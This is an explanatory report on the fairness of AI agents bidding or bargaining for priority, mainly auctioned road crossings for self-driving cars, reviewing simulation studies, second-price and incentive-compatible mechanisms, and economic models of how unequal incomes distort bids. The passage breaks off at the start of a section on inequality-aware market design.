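# Fairness when AI agents negotiate priority for users of unequal wealth

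## What does it mean for an AI agent to buy its user's place in line?

AI agents can bid, pay or bargain so that the people they act for get something before others do, such as a turn at a road crossing, a slot on a busy computer, or the last room in a hotel. If priority goes to whoever pays most, people with more money tend to wait less, and they can often afford better agents too.

Two self-driving cars reach a crossing together. One carries a traveller who is late for a flight, and the other, which has the right of way, carries a passenger on a routine shopping trip. The software agent driving each car has a small budget. The traveller's agent would pay up to 30 cents to go first, and the shopper's agent would give up its turn for anything above 10. They settle on 20 cents within a few milliseconds, without either passenger noticing, and the shopper's car brakes. In *Auction-based autonomous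 intersection management* (2013), Carlino, Boyles and Stone used the same two trips to argue for pricing turns at crossings, since a delay presumably hurts the traveller far more than the shopper.

The argument is strongest when the two passengers are about equally rich. But the shopper may be wealthy and willing to spend 50 cents to save half a minute, while the traveller can afford only 30. If the crossing sold the turn to the higher bidder, the shopper would go first and the traveller would wait, despite having a plane to catch.

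### The basic terms

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) applies the word to anyone who deploys an AI agent, including a business or platform whose agents deal with customers. A principal who is a person using an AI service can also be called a user. A delegate is an AI agent that has authority to bid, bargain or book for a principal. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to distinguish agents that pursue a goal and plan the steps themselves from tools, which follow commands.

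Priority is the right to use a shared resource before others who also want it. At a road crossing, for example, traffic lights and right-of-way rules now decide who goes first. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020) classes crossing as a competitive problem, because each vehicle needs the same patch of road as soon as possible and gains nothing by helping the others. Mariani and colleagues say any replacement for the current rules must keep delays short, prevent collisions and let every car cross eventually. A pure price rule can fail on the last requirement, since a car with no money may wait for as long as richer ones keep arriving.

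Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay for something. Value of time is the amount a person would pay to save a unit of travel or waiting time. Someone who would pay 30 cents to avoid a 30-second wait has a value of time of one cent a second, or $36 an hour. *Pay for intersection priority* (Lin and Jabari, 2020) uses value of time as its measure of urgency. Both measures depend on wealth as well as need, so Lin and Jabari warn that intersection auctions can widen the gap between rich and poor, even though they favour letting drivers trade priority.

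### How a second-price auction works

Many proposals for selling priority use the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey described it in 1961. Suppose three cars wait at a crossing, and an intersection manager (software that decides which vehicle may use which part of the crossing, and when) sells the next turn. The turn is worth 50 cents to Ana, 30 to Ben and 20 to Chloe, and their agents bid those amounts. Ana goes first and pays 30 cents, which is 20 cents less than the turn is worth to her. Ben and Chloe pay nothing.

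None of the three could have gained by bidding differently. If Ben's agent had outbid Ana's by offering 60 cents, he would have paid 50 for a turn worth 30 to him and lost 20. If Ana's agent had lowered its bid to 35, she would still have won and paid 30. If it had bid 25, she would have lost to Ben and missed the chance to pay 30 for a turn worth more than 30 to her. An agent's bid determines only whether its user wins, and the other bids set the price. Economists call a mechanism incentive-compatible when no participant gains by misreporting what priority is worth to them.

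If winners paid their own bids instead, Ana's agent would want to bid 31 cents, just above Ben, and would have to guess what Ben's agent was about to bid. If the agents guess badly enough, the turn can go to someone who values it less, as Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* explains. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) describes auctions in which the drivers at the front of each lane do best by honestly reporting how much they value their time.

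Ana's 50-cent bid is honest only in the sense that it accurately reports what she would pay. The intersection manager cannot determine from it whether she has an emergency or a large salary.

The honesty also depends on there being a seller who takes the money. In the opening case one car paid the other, so both agents had reason to bluff. The shopper's agent would have accepted 11 cents but could have held out for 25, and the traveller's agent would have paid 29 but could have refused to go above 15. If both had stuck to their bluffs, a trade that suited both passengers would have failed. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that rules cannot, in general, remove this problem. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes their theorem as covering a buyer and a seller whose private valuations are independent and overlap in range. No mechanism for such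 a pair can at once make every worthwhile trade, reward honesty, leave both sides willing to take part and run without an outside subsidy. If the mechanism does not reward honesty, the agent that bluffs better gets a better deal.

### What automation changes

People have always been able to pay others to let them go first, but drivers seldom do so at a crossing because haggling would take longer than waiting. Carlino and colleagues judged auctions at every crossing "infeasible for human drivers" and assigned the bidding to a "wallet agent", software that bids for the driver from a budget the driver sets. Shahidi and colleagues argue more generally that AI agents cut transaction costs, the effort of finding prices, negotiating and checking that the other side delivers. This makes it practical to use market designs that previously existed mainly in theory.

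Users can therefore pay for priority many times a day, and small payments add up. A commuter who passes 20 crossings each way and pays 5 cents at each spends $2 a day, or about $500 over 250 working days. A well-paid driver may barely notice the sum, but a badly paid one may decide to save it by waiting at 40 crossings a day.

Agents could also trade priority in settings other than roads. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of two personal assistants that try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One pays the other to yield, using a currency that agents trade among themselves, and the assistant that yields can spend it on a later request that matters more to its user. Human negotiators want to finish because their time is scarce, but an agent is limited by computing power. Shahidi and colleagues note that an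 agent can therefore start earlier, keep many negotiations open at once and carry on for longer. They also note that when AI makes tailored job applications almost effortless to send, employers receive so many that they find it harder to pick out the right candidate. Booking systems could become overloaded in the same way if each agent kept ten requests open in the hope that one would succeed.

Delegation adds a source of error that people who pay for themselves do not face. A user cannot say in advance what a minute is worth on every occasion, and an agent may misread what the user did say. The bid the intersection manager receives is therefore the agent's estimate of its user's willingness to pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that higher bids might need the user's approval. That is sensible when booking a hotel room, but a user cannot approve a bid that must be decided in milliseconds.

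### Ways to order a queue

Price is one of five basic rules for deciding who goes first.

- Arrival: whoever came first goes first. The original design for self-driving crossings worked like this, as Santos, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies*, recount: a car's software asked for a slot, and the intersection manager granted it unless an earlier reservation conflicted.
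- Lottery: chance decides, and the urgent have the same odds as everyone else.
- Need: the most urgent or most important use goes first. Ambulances get through on this principle, and bus lanes apply a version of it.
- Price: the highest bidder goes first, or anyone who pays a posted fee.
- Points: people spend an allowance that they cannot top up with money. Karma is the best-known form. Its users earn points by yielding a resource and spend them to obtain it.

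Each rule has variants. In *Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows*, Ghori, Adil and colleagues (2025) treat arrival order as a standard of fairness that a controller may bend. They optimise traffic flow while constraining the number of pairwise reversals, in which one vehicle crosses ahead of another that arrived earlier. *Fair and Safe* (2025) includes a weight that rises with the time a vehicle has waited but stops rising after ten time steps, so that no vehicle gains too large a claim. Rules can also be combined, as in Roocroft and Rinaldi's (2025) proposal for second-price auctions for green time at traffic signals, with extra priority for the types of transport that public policy favours.

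Need is a seemingly obvious basis for priority, but it is hard to establish from agents' own claims. If agents can claim urgency without giving anything up, every agent that serves its user will claim the maximum. Lin and Jabari expect such a system to fail as honest drivers lose out to exaggerators and stop taking part. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, trace the problem to a theorem that Aanund Hylland published in 1980. The theorem covers one-off decisions with at least three possible outcomes and no payments. If a rule for such decisions makes honesty everyone's best policy and leaves no change available that would help someone without harming anyone, it amounts to picking a person at random and giving them their favourite outcome. A lottery is therefore roughly the best option without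 either checking claims or requiring agents to give something up to make them.

An ambulance service can check whether a trip is urgent, but nobody can do this for ordinary trips, so designers make users give something up to claim urgency. Under a price rule, users give up money, which is scarcer for some people than for others. Elokda and colleagues object that monetary schemes inherit existing inequalities of income and wealth. Under karma, users accept a worse position in some future queue, which everyone has reason to care about.

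### Three advantages that wealth can buy

A larger budget is the most visible advantage and, at least in theory, the easiest to remove, since a designer can cap bids or replace money with points. It matters only where priority depends on money.

The advantage of a better agent is harder to remove through rules. Sharp and colleagues break an agent's quality into reasoning ability, speed, reliability, access to outside tools and data, and disposition, meaning tendencies such as aggressiveness in negotiation. How much these qualities help depends on the rule for allocating priority. In a single second-price auction, the best strategy is so simple that a cheap agent can follow it, provided it knows what its user wants. Skill can help far more in bargaining, or in spreading one budget over a day of auctions. Early evidence suggests that it does help in bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*,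 an experimental marketplace where AI agents haggled over their users' belongings, people whose agents ran on a stronger model got better outcomes.

Wealthy users can also get ahead by running more agents or faster ones. Sharp and colleagues class speed under quality, but in a queue it has much the same effect as number, because both let one user make more attempts before other people have made their first. The effect is strongest under rules that ignore money altogether, so removing money from the rule does not by itself stop wealth from affecting the result. If a booking system serves requests in order of arrival, the quickest agent is first in line. If it holds a lottery, ten agents can get ten tickets unless the operator checks whether they all belong to one person. Carlino and colleagues describe a similar loophole in credit systems and advise giving credits to each driver instead of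 each car, since wealthy people could buy extra cars to collect extra credits.

Sharp and colleagues call the wider pattern agentic inequality, meaning differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to AI agents or from differences in the agents' quality and number. They do not treat it as inevitable. Software is cheap to copy, and a widely available agent could give poorer users help that once required an expensive professional. Much depends on whether extra computing power keeps improving results. Shahidi and colleagues expect the gains to level off eventually, and then a free or bundled agent might be nearly as good as a premium one. While the gains last, an agent's price could rise with the stakes of the transaction, and the people who most need a place might be unable to afford an agent that could win it.

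### What exists today

Automated traders on financial exchanges already pay for precedence. Most exchanges fill orders at the same price in order of arrival, and Aldridge describes how trading firms invest in speed to arrive first, so money buys an earlier place even though the queue's formal rules don't take it into account. Marketplaces for AI agents exist as experiments. In one, Project Deal, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for real goods such as a snowboard, but not for places in a line. Agents also have shared technical standards for using tools, making payments and proving identity, but Aldridge points out that none of these determines who gets a scarce resource. An agent can therefore pay for priority only where somebody has built a system that sells it.

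The contested holiday booking is still a thought experiment, and auctioned crossings for self-driving cars exist only in simulation. In 2024, Santos and colleagues described systems of this kind as "still far from ready" for real-world use. They attributed much of the delay to unsettled legal and ethical questions, because they thought the main technical parts were already available. Simulations can show whether an auction moves traffic, but they are weaker evidence of how rich and poor drivers would fare, because the researchers decide how rich the drivers are. Carlino and colleagues, for instance, gave each simulated driver a budget drawn uniformly from 0 to 500 cents, which is a far flatter spread of wealth than any real city has.

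## How would cars bid for the right to cross an intersection?

Auctioned crossings grew out of a system that involved no money. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, replaced traffic lights with an intersection manager that takes bookings from cars. Later, other researchers charged for bookings, tried to protect drivers who bid little, and then asked whether charging helped. Researchers tested all of these designs on simulated traffic.

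### Reserving a path

In Dresner and Stone's system, a car's agent requests a reservation from the intersection manager, giving the car's arrival time, speed and size. If the car's path conflicts with an existing reservation, the manager rejects the request or makes a counter-offer, and the agent can try again. No car may enter without a reservation, so a lost message might delay someone by ten seconds but should not cause a crash. Cars whose paths do not meet can cross at the same moment, and nobody waits at a red light when the cross street is empty. Carlino and colleagues say this can reduce delay by up to two orders of magnitude at very congested crossings.

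In the basic version, the first car to ask gets the slot. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (Vasirani and Ossowski, 2012) shows how this can make more cars wait than necessary. Suppose a car turning left would cut across the paths of five others, none of which conflict with one another. If the left-turning car asks first, the other five have to wait for it, but if it asks last, they cross together and it is the only one that waits. Ghori and colleagues describe how strict arrival order also breaks up platoons, which are groups of cars that could have crossed close together.

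Reservations also create a problem that traffic lights do not. If a car books a slot while the car in front of it has none, the front car blocks the road and neither can move. Dresner and Stone's manager therefore keeps a distance limit for each lane. It estimates a car's distance by multiplying its arrival speed by the time until it arrives, so a car due in 8 seconds at 10 metres a second is 80 metres away. If the manager rejects that car's request, it ignores requests from further back in the same lane until it has granted one from within 80 metres. The limit therefore also determines whose bids count in an auction.

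### Auctioning the reservations

Vasirani and Ossowski kept the booking system but changed how it assigns slots. They divided the crossing into small squares and time into short steps. A car needs particular squares at particular moments, and getting only some of them is useless, so agents bid for whole bundles in what economists call a combinatorial auction. The agent only has to add a sum of money to its usual request, and the manager works out from the car's path which squares it needs and when.

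The manager spends one second collecting bids and another choosing winners. It looks for the set of compatible requests with the highest total value. Suppose a car turning left bids 100 cents, and two cars coming straight through, which conflict with it but not with each other, bid 60 and 50. Together the two offer 110 cents, so they go and the left-turner waits. If the left-turner had bid 120, it would have gone alone and held up both cars. An auction can therefore raise the total value of the winning bids while letting fewer cars through.

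With up to 80 bids in a round, the manager cannot check every combination in a second, so it builds a set one bid at a time. It usually adds one of the highest remaining bids but sometimes a random one, and removes any bid that clashes with the new one. It repeats this until time runs out and keeps the best set. In heavy traffic, about 96% of the sets it found were worth at least 95% as much as the best set found by a search 100 times longer.

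Winners pay what they bid, so agents have a reason to underbid. A rule that rewards honest bidding exists for bundles as well as single items, but Vasirani and Ossowski thought it would take too much computation. They argued that underbidding would only reduce the operator's revenue. That seems too optimistic, since underbidding can also change who wins. Their design lets an agent replace its bid when its arrival time changes, but the new bid cannot be lower than the old one. Otherwise an agent could scare off rivals with an inflated bid and then rebook the same slot for less.

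The first test of the auction used a single crossing, where most drivers bid around 100 cents and a few bid anywhere from 10 to 10,000 cents. High bidders typically had about 30% less delay than low bidders, but bidding more than 1,000 cents made little further difference. Even a driver with unlimited funds had to get close enough to the crossing for the bid to count, and might have to bid again if traffic changed the car's arrival time.

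In light traffic, the auction and arrival order produced roughly the same average delay. As traffic grew, average delay rose noticeably more under the auction, and the manager rejected up to four times as many requests. This happened because, as in the left-turn example, a single high bid can beat several lower bids from cars that could have crossed together.

Vasirani and Ossowski say that their auction cannot refuse a poor driver forever, because once a car stops at the edge of the crossing, the distance limit shuts out its rivals. But as they describe it, the limit applies to each lane separately, so it holds back cars behind the stopped one, and it is hard to see how it would hold back a stream of richer cars on another road. They address the wider question of rich and poor only in a footnote, which suggests that rich drivers would at least contribute more to road upkeep.

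### Prices that steer traffic

To bring the average delay back down, Vasirani and Ossowski let prices influence which way people drive. Each intersection manager sets a price for each road that leads into its crossing, and raises it when too many cars come that way. If p(t) is the current price, s is the number of cars the manager is willing to serve from that road, and z(t) is the number of cars in excess of s, the next price is

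p(t+1) = p(t) + p(t) · z(t)/s

Suppose the price is 10 cents, the manager will serve 20 cars, and 25 want to cross. Excess demand is 5, so the price rises by 10 × 5/20 = 2.5 cents, to 12.5. If the higher price sends some drivers elsewhere and only 16 cars come next time, excess demand is −4 and the price falls by a fifth, back to 10 cents. Vasirani and Ossowski set the supply (20 cars in this example) at half the number of cars at which the road carries the most traffic, so prices begin to rise well before a jam forms.

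They also set the minimum price at zero so that quiet roads would be free. But the formula only multiplies the current price, so taken literally, it would keep a price of zero at zero however many cars arrived. A working system would need a small positive minimum.

In the full design, this price is the reserve price, the lowest bid the manager will consider. A car's agent looks up the reserve prices and picks the shortest route on which its bid meets the price at every crossing. A driver who can bid only a little may therefore be given a longer route before any auction begins.

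The test used a simplified road map of Madrid, with more than 11,000 cars setting out over 50 minutes of a morning rush hour. Drivers who bid between 150 and 200 cents had about half the delay of those who bid less than 50. This time the average driver gained as well, with average travel times lower than under arrival order for 30 of the 42 pairs of starting points and destinations. The average trip fell from 56 minutes to 22 on one busy route, and rose from 9.8 minutes to 12.5 on the route with the largest proportional increase.

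Pricing across the network therefore more than made up for the delay the auctions added, mostly by rerouting drivers. When Vasirani and Ossowski kept the changing prices but dropped the auctions, average travel time fell slightly further. The comparison also favored pricing because, when cars crossed in order of arrival, the simulated drivers always took the route that would have been shortest on empty roads, even when it was jammed. Navigation software that steers around jams might have achieved part of the gain without charging anyone.

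### Wallets and shared bids

In 2013, Carlino and colleagues left drivers' routes alone and used money only to decide the order in which cars cross each intersection. Their auctions work at stop signs, traffic lights and reservation crossings, and cars further back can add to the front car's bid.

In their example, B waits at the front of one lane with G behind. B bids 30 cents and G adds 20. The strongest rival is E, whose lane offers 40 cents in total. B wins, and B and G split the second-highest bid, 40 cents, in proportion to their offers. B offered 60% of the winning 50 cents, so it pays 24 cents and G pays 16. G has moved up one place but must now bid again for its own turn, and it will have spent its 16 cents for nothing if new arrivals in other lanes keep outbidding it.

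At a traffic light, agents bid for a phase, which is a period of green for certain movements. Several cars can cross in one phase, so more agents have a reason to contribute to the bid.

Carlino and colleagues programmed three kinds of wallet agent. A "free-rider" wallet never bids. A "static" wallet always bids the same amount, which would suit an ambulance if the amount were high enough. A "fair" wallet, meant for ordinary drivers, bids the money left for the trip divided by the number of crossings still ahead, and never pays for the car in front. With 200 cents and 20 crossings to go, it bids 10 cents. If it wins and pays only 4, it has 196 cents for 19 crossings and bids about 10.3 cents next time. These savings add up, so its bids tend to rise towards the end of a trip.

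The name "fair" refers only to how the wallet spreads its own budget. On the same route, a driver with 500 cents starts out bidding five times as much as a driver with 100. Carlino and colleagues write that users would ideally also give the wallet a deadline or a limit on what to pay for each minute saved. But crossing one intersection sooner may save no time overall if the next is jammed, so they used simpler rules.

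### System bids

Carlino and colleagues added "system bids", in which the operator multiplies some drivers' bids, to stop richer drivers from indefinitely holding up a driver with no money.

One multiplier grows with the number of seconds a car has been stuck. The system adds one cent to each bid before multiplying, so that even a bid of zero grows. Leaving the other multipliers aside, a car that bids nothing counts as bidding 60 cents after a minute's wait, which beats a newcomer offering 50. Drivers aren't charged for the boost, and no winner pays more than its own wallet offered. Money still matters among people who have waited the same time, since a 10-cent bid counts as 660 cents after a minute. A high enough bid can also always beat the boost.

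The other multipliers help traffic flow, whatever the driver's budget. They favour cars heading for emptier roads, cars whose departure would unblock others, and cars whose paths don't conflict with those of cars already crossing. Carlino and colleagues set the strength of each multiplier by hand.

The researchers tested the auctions on street maps of Austin, Baton Rouge, San Francisco and Seattle. In each run, 30,000 drivers set out over three hours, each travelling between random points in the city with a budget of 0 to 500 cents. They ran each city with three sets of drivers. For comparison, they tried "equal votes", in which every car's bid counts as one. The table gives average trip times in seconds.

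| City | Arrival order | Equal votes | Auction | Equal votes with system bids | Auction with system bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 4,846 | 4,805 | 4,647 | 4,696 | 4,337 |
| Baton Rouge | 1,599 | 1,752 | 1,821 | 1,240 | 1,236 |
| San Francisco | 1,883 | 1,878 | 1,596 | 1,593 | 1,573 |
| Seattle | 4,713 | 2,926 | 2,666 | 3,599 | 3,488 |

Without system bids, auctions cut the average trip in San Francisco from 1,883 seconds to 1,596, but lengthened it in Baton Rouge from 1,599 to 1,821. Adding system bids cut the Baton Rouge average to 1,236 seconds. In Seattle, adding them lengthened the average trip from 2,666 seconds to 3,488, though trips were still much shorter under either auction than under arrival order.

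The equal-vote columns show how much of this depended on money. In Baton Rouge, equal votes with system bids took 1,240 seconds, almost the same as the auction with system bids, so drivers' budgets contributed almost nothing to the improvement there. In San Francisco, the plain auction clearly beat plain equal votes, but adding system bids closed nearly all of the gap. Carlino and colleagues say that firmer conclusions would need more trials and better-tuned system bids. They also note that every driver used the same bidding strategy, whereas agents in a real market would try to outwit each other.

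Carlino and colleagues concede that whether the scheme favours wealthy drivers is a political and legal question, and they claim only that system bids "partially address" it. They do not report trip times separately for rich and poor drivers, but they give an indirect measure, a second average in which drivers with larger budgets count for more. In San Francisco, the plain auction's average trip time falls from 1,596 seconds to 1,552 with this weighting, which suggests that bigger budgets bought faster trips. With system bids, the two averages are only 9 seconds apart. They conclude that, outside Austin, system bids helped low bidders until they were almost indistinguishable from high bidders, which also means that high bidders gained little from their larger budgets.

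### Making honest bids the best policy

Carlino and colleagues used the second-price rule, which rewards honesty when everyone affected is already in the auction. But new cars keep arriving at an intersection, so a driver who loses one round faces new rivals in the next, and a price based only on the cars present leaves out the delay that a winner causes to later arrivals. In *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions*, Rey, Levin and Dixit used simulations to show that agents can gain by misreporting under such prices. They then designed a payment that accounts for future arrivals.

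Each agent declares its user's value of time once, when the car reaches the front of its lane. The manager lets the car with the highest declared value go first and charges each driver the expected cost of the delay that driver imposes on others, including those who have not arrived yet. Estimating this cost requires data on how often cars arrive and how widely drivers' values of time vary, which Rey and colleagues expect the manager to learn by observing traffic.

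Under this rule, if an agent exaggerates the value of its user's time, the only extra drivers it overtakes are those whose time is worth more than its user's. The user gains time valued at their own rate but pays for it at the higher rate of the drivers they passed. If an agent understates the value, it lets past drivers whose time is worth less than its user's, and the payment it avoids is smaller than the value of the time its user loses.

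Rey and colleagues give an example with three lanes, in which each car takes one second to cross and values of time range from $5 to $10 an hour. One driver values time at $7 an hour, or 0.19 cents a second, and faces one rival with a higher value and one with a lower value. If the driver's agent declares the true $7, the driver can expect to wait 1.25 seconds and pay 0.45 cents, for a total cost of 0.69 cents including the value of the time spent waiting. If the agent declares the minimum of $5, the driver pays nothing but can expect to wait 4.12 seconds, which costs about 0.80 cents, roughly a tenth of a cent more than being honest.

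In simulations with a million drivers, bidding honestly was almost always a driver's best strategy under the new payments, but it did not make waits more equal. In congested traffic, waiting times rose steeply for drivers with the lowest values of time. In their comparison of auction designs, Rey and colleagues list their own as one that does not consider fairness. The highest value of time they simulated was also only twice the lowest, a much narrower range than real incomes suggest.

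### Would a lottery do as well?

It was still unclear why auctioning turns should shorten the average trip. Levin and Boyles (2015) investigated this in *Intersection Auctions and Reservation-Based Control in Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, simulating about 28,800 trips on a 24-junction network modelled on Sioux Falls. The simulated drivers kept adjusting their routes towards the point at which nobody could save time by switching. At every junction, each car bid its driver's value of time, which the researchers assumed to be proportional to income.

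Auctions shortened the average trip by 496 seconds compared with letting cars cross in arrival order. Levin and Boyles then replaced the auction with a lottery among the cars at the front of their lanes, which shortened the average trip by 476 seconds compared with arrival order.

Arrival order gives a busy road too small a share of the crossing. Cars that have had to wait for traffic from another road have earlier arrival times, so they go next even if the other road is far busier. The busy road's queue then grows until it blocks other traffic. In a lottery, a long queue always has another car ready for the next draw, while a short queue runs out, so the busy road gets more turns. An auction works in much the same way, because the next car in a lane may bid high or low. On one road that Levin and Boyles examined, the average queue was 58 cars under arrival order, 30 under the auction and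 25 under the lottery.

High bidders gained little. Most drivers who valued their time above the average saved no more of it than anyone else. Some who valued it at $69 an hour or more were the only ones to save noticeably more, and there were so few drivers in that group that the results varied widely. High bidders won more auctions but often could not use their turn because a low bidder was in front of them. Levin and Boyles also tried letting cars pay for those ahead, as G did for B. This shortened waits at crossings, but the roads between them became more congested and the overall saving disappeared. Rich drivers did no better than before, since the small bids from a long queue could add up to more than one large bid.

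These findings seem hard to reconcile with Vasirani and Ossowski's Madrid results, in which high bidders had half the delay of low bidders. Reserve prices may explain some of the gap, because in Madrid a high bid also gave access to shorter routes, but they cannot explain the 30% advantage at a single crossing, where there were no routes to choose. The two simulations differ in so many other ways that it is hard to say which is closer to real traffic.

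Still, if a free lottery cuts average travel time almost as much as an auction, that reduction doesn't justify charging drivers. The charge would have to be justified by getting the most valuable trips through sooner, and in Sioux Falls the auction hardly did that, even though every agent bid honestly.

### Recent designs

Newer auctions are faster, and some run on ordinary traffic lights. *GAMEOPT+* (Suriyarachchi, Chandra and colleagues, 2024) uses bids to set the order in which cars enter and a separate program to set their speeds. The number of possible orders grows rapidly as more cars arrive, but ranking bids is quick. The system takes less than 10 milliseconds with over 10,000 vehicles an hour, whereas each round of Vasirani and Ossowski's auction took two seconds.

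Roocroft and Rinaldi (2025), in *Policy-oriented Multimodal Auction-based Traffic Signal Control through Connected Vehicles*, simulated a real intersection in Bordeaux using the city's traffic counts from April 2024. Wallet agents bid for cyclists and motorists, and can raise a user's bid to as much as double as the wait grows longer. To favour cycling, the auctioneer multiplies cyclists' bids before picking the winning phase. Larger multipliers shortened cyclists' delays and lengthened motor vehicles' delays, but both groups did better than under fixed-time lights as long as cyclists' bids counted at least as much as motorists'. Average payments were only 1 to 1.5 euro cents.

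Roocroft and Rinaldi also tried counting bids from cyclists further away. Extending the range from 5 metres to 50 cut the average delay from about 150 seconds per kilometre to just under 100, and roughly tripled payments, to 3 cents. They compared the auction with a fixed-time controller. The real crossing in Bordeaux has a more responsive one, but its design is confidential, so the auction may look better than it would against the actual lights. The researchers acknowledge that multiplying bids might weaken the incentive to bid honestly, and they call for real-world tests. *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles* (2025) uses a similar auction, in which bids also rise with waiting time, to limit how many cars enter an area.

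In all these auctions, any money paid goes to the operator. In Lin and Jabari's scheme, the winners instead pay the cars that yield.

Other recent designs do without payment. *Fair and Safe* ranks vehicles by several measures of fairness, and *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) proposes a non-monetary framework for crossings used by self-driving cars. *LIDSA* (2026) criticises reservation systems because they cannot reason about a vehicle's intent or priority. Its system assigns right of way by interpreting each vehicle's intent, then checks the decision against fixed safety rules.

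## Does the highest bid show who needs to go first?

Among people with similar incomes, the highest bid usually shows who needs to go first. When incomes differ, a high bid can come from someone in a hurry or from someone who will hardly miss the money.

### The efficiency argument

Suppose a turn at a crossing is worth 20 cents to one driver and 12 cents to another. If the second driver holds the turn, both would gain if the first driver bought it for 15 cents. If the turn initially goes to the highest bidder, no such trade remains. Economists call this outcome efficient, and it maximises total willingness to pay.

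Lariviere (2018), in *Priority Queues and Consumer Surplus*, compared a single line with a system that sells two levels of priority and serves the same number of people. The paid system always produces more total value for customers and seller combined, because customers with the highest waiting costs wait less. Customers might overstate these costs if the seller asked, but *An optimal mechanism charging for priority in a queue* (2020) describes earlier work showing that a suitable menu of prices gives each customer a reason to buy the level that matches their true cost. Free queues also tend to attract too many people, and bidding for priority can correct this.

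These results all measure the cost of waiting in money, so a rich person who would pay 20 cents to avoid waiting counts as having a greater need than a poor person who would pay 12 cents.

### What a bid measures

Let h be the harm that waiting would do to a user, measured in units of wellbeing, and let λ be the user's marginal utility of money, meaning the harm of losing one dollar. A user will pay until losing the money hurts as much as waiting would. For small sums, this gives

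bid ≈ h / λ

Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. Under that assumption, losing 1% of income hurts everyone equally, λ equals 1/income, and the bid is proportional to h × income.

Suppose losing a thousandth of an hour's income does anyone one unit of harm. A earns $20 an hour, so A would pay 2 cents to avoid each unit. B earns $100 an hour and would pay 10 cents. If waiting would do A 6 units of harm and B 2 units, A bids 12 cents and B bids 20 cents. B goes first, although waiting would hurt A three times as much.

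If both earned $20 an hour, A would bid 12 cents and B would bid 4. If both earned $100, the bids would be 60 and 20. A would rightly go first in both cases, because their incomes are equal. When B earns five times as much as A, A wins only if waiting hurts A more than five times as much as it hurts B.

The outcome also depends on how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. A would narrowly outbid B if λ fell only with the square root of income, but B would outbid A by more than eight to one if λ fell with the square of income.

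The formula casts some doubt on the simulations of auctioned crossings. In their Sioux Falls study, Levin and Boyles assumed that each driver's value of time was proportional to income. If utility is logarithmic, this implies that a minute's wait hurts every driver equally. An auction among such drivers can sort them by income but not by need, because their needs don't differ.

Ride-hailing companies already use prices in a similar way, raising fares when there are too few drivers. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues write in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) that this surge pricing is supposed to direct rides to the neediest passengers, but in practice the rides go to those who can afford them.

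### Total willingness to pay and total welfare

Sending B first is the better choice in money terms, because the turn is worth 20 cents to B and 12 to A. But it is worse for wellbeing, causing 6 units of harm, compared with 2 if A goes first and an average of 4 with a coin toss. In a second-price auction, B also pays 12 cents, which adds 1.2 units of harm to B.

Adding up willingness to pay treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, point out that the standard case for market prices depends on this assumption, which becomes less reliable as wealth becomes more unequal. Their 2018 draft links the assumption to the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, under which a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do.

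If A received B's 12 cents, the money would make up for all 6 units of harm to A, leaving only the 1.2 units that B loses by paying. That is less than the 2 units of harm from sending A first. So the auction does better than a rule based on need if A gets the money, and much worse if the money benefits nobody.

### When equal shares beat prices

In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...?*, Weitzman (1977) worked out when a market price meets people's needs better than giving everyone the same amount. His model covers goods that people can have in varying amounts, so it fits a week of turns at a crossing better than a single turn.

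In the model, a person buys

x = a − bλp + ε

where p is the price, λ is the person's marginal utility of money (scaled so that its average is 1), ε is how far the person's need lies above or below average, and a and b are constants. The ideal amount is what the person would buy if everyone had the same income, which is the average amount plus ε. Weitzman scores each system by the average squared gap between what people get and this ideal. Equal rations ignore differences in need, so their score is the variance of need, V(ε). Prices respond to need but also to income, and their score is b²p²V(λ). The advantage of prices over rations is therefore

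δ = V(ε) − b²p²V(λ)

Suppose people get an average of 10 priority turns a week. Half need 12 and half need 8, and each half contains equal numbers of rich and poor people. Each system's score is the average squared gap between the turns people need and the turns they get, so lower is better. If everyone gets 10 turns, each person is 2 turns away from what they need, and the score is 4. If turns are sold at the market price, and poor people buy 3 fewer than they need while rich people buy 3 more, the score is 9, so rationing does better. A poor person who needs 12 turns gets 9, while a rich person who needs 8 gets 11. If income shifted purchases by only one turn, the score would be 1 and selling turns would do better.

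Prices therefore work best when needs vary widely and incomes are fairly equal. Weitzman adds that a higher market price strengthens the case for rationing, other things being equal, because it magnifies the effect of income. This is a problem for priority auctions, since prices are highest at the busiest times.

The formula can also be calculated without measuring anyone's wellbeing, as twice the variance of purchases among people with the same income minus the variance of purchases among everyone. In the example this gives 8 − 13 = −5, the same answer as before. An operator that knew its customers' incomes could run this test on its own records.

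Weitzman assumed that need and income are unrelated. He also ignored what happens to the revenue, though he warned that it "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". He limited the argument to goods that society wants to distribute by need as an end in itself, such as medical care and legal aid. These goods include hospital appointments but may not include turns at a crossing. For ordinary goods, a poor person might reasonably prefer the money to the good.

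### Designing markets for unequal incomes

More recent work, known as inequality-aware market design, takes the revenue into account. Dworczak and colleagues looked for the rules that maximise total wellbeing in a market where only the buyers and sellers themselves know how much they value the good and how much they value money.

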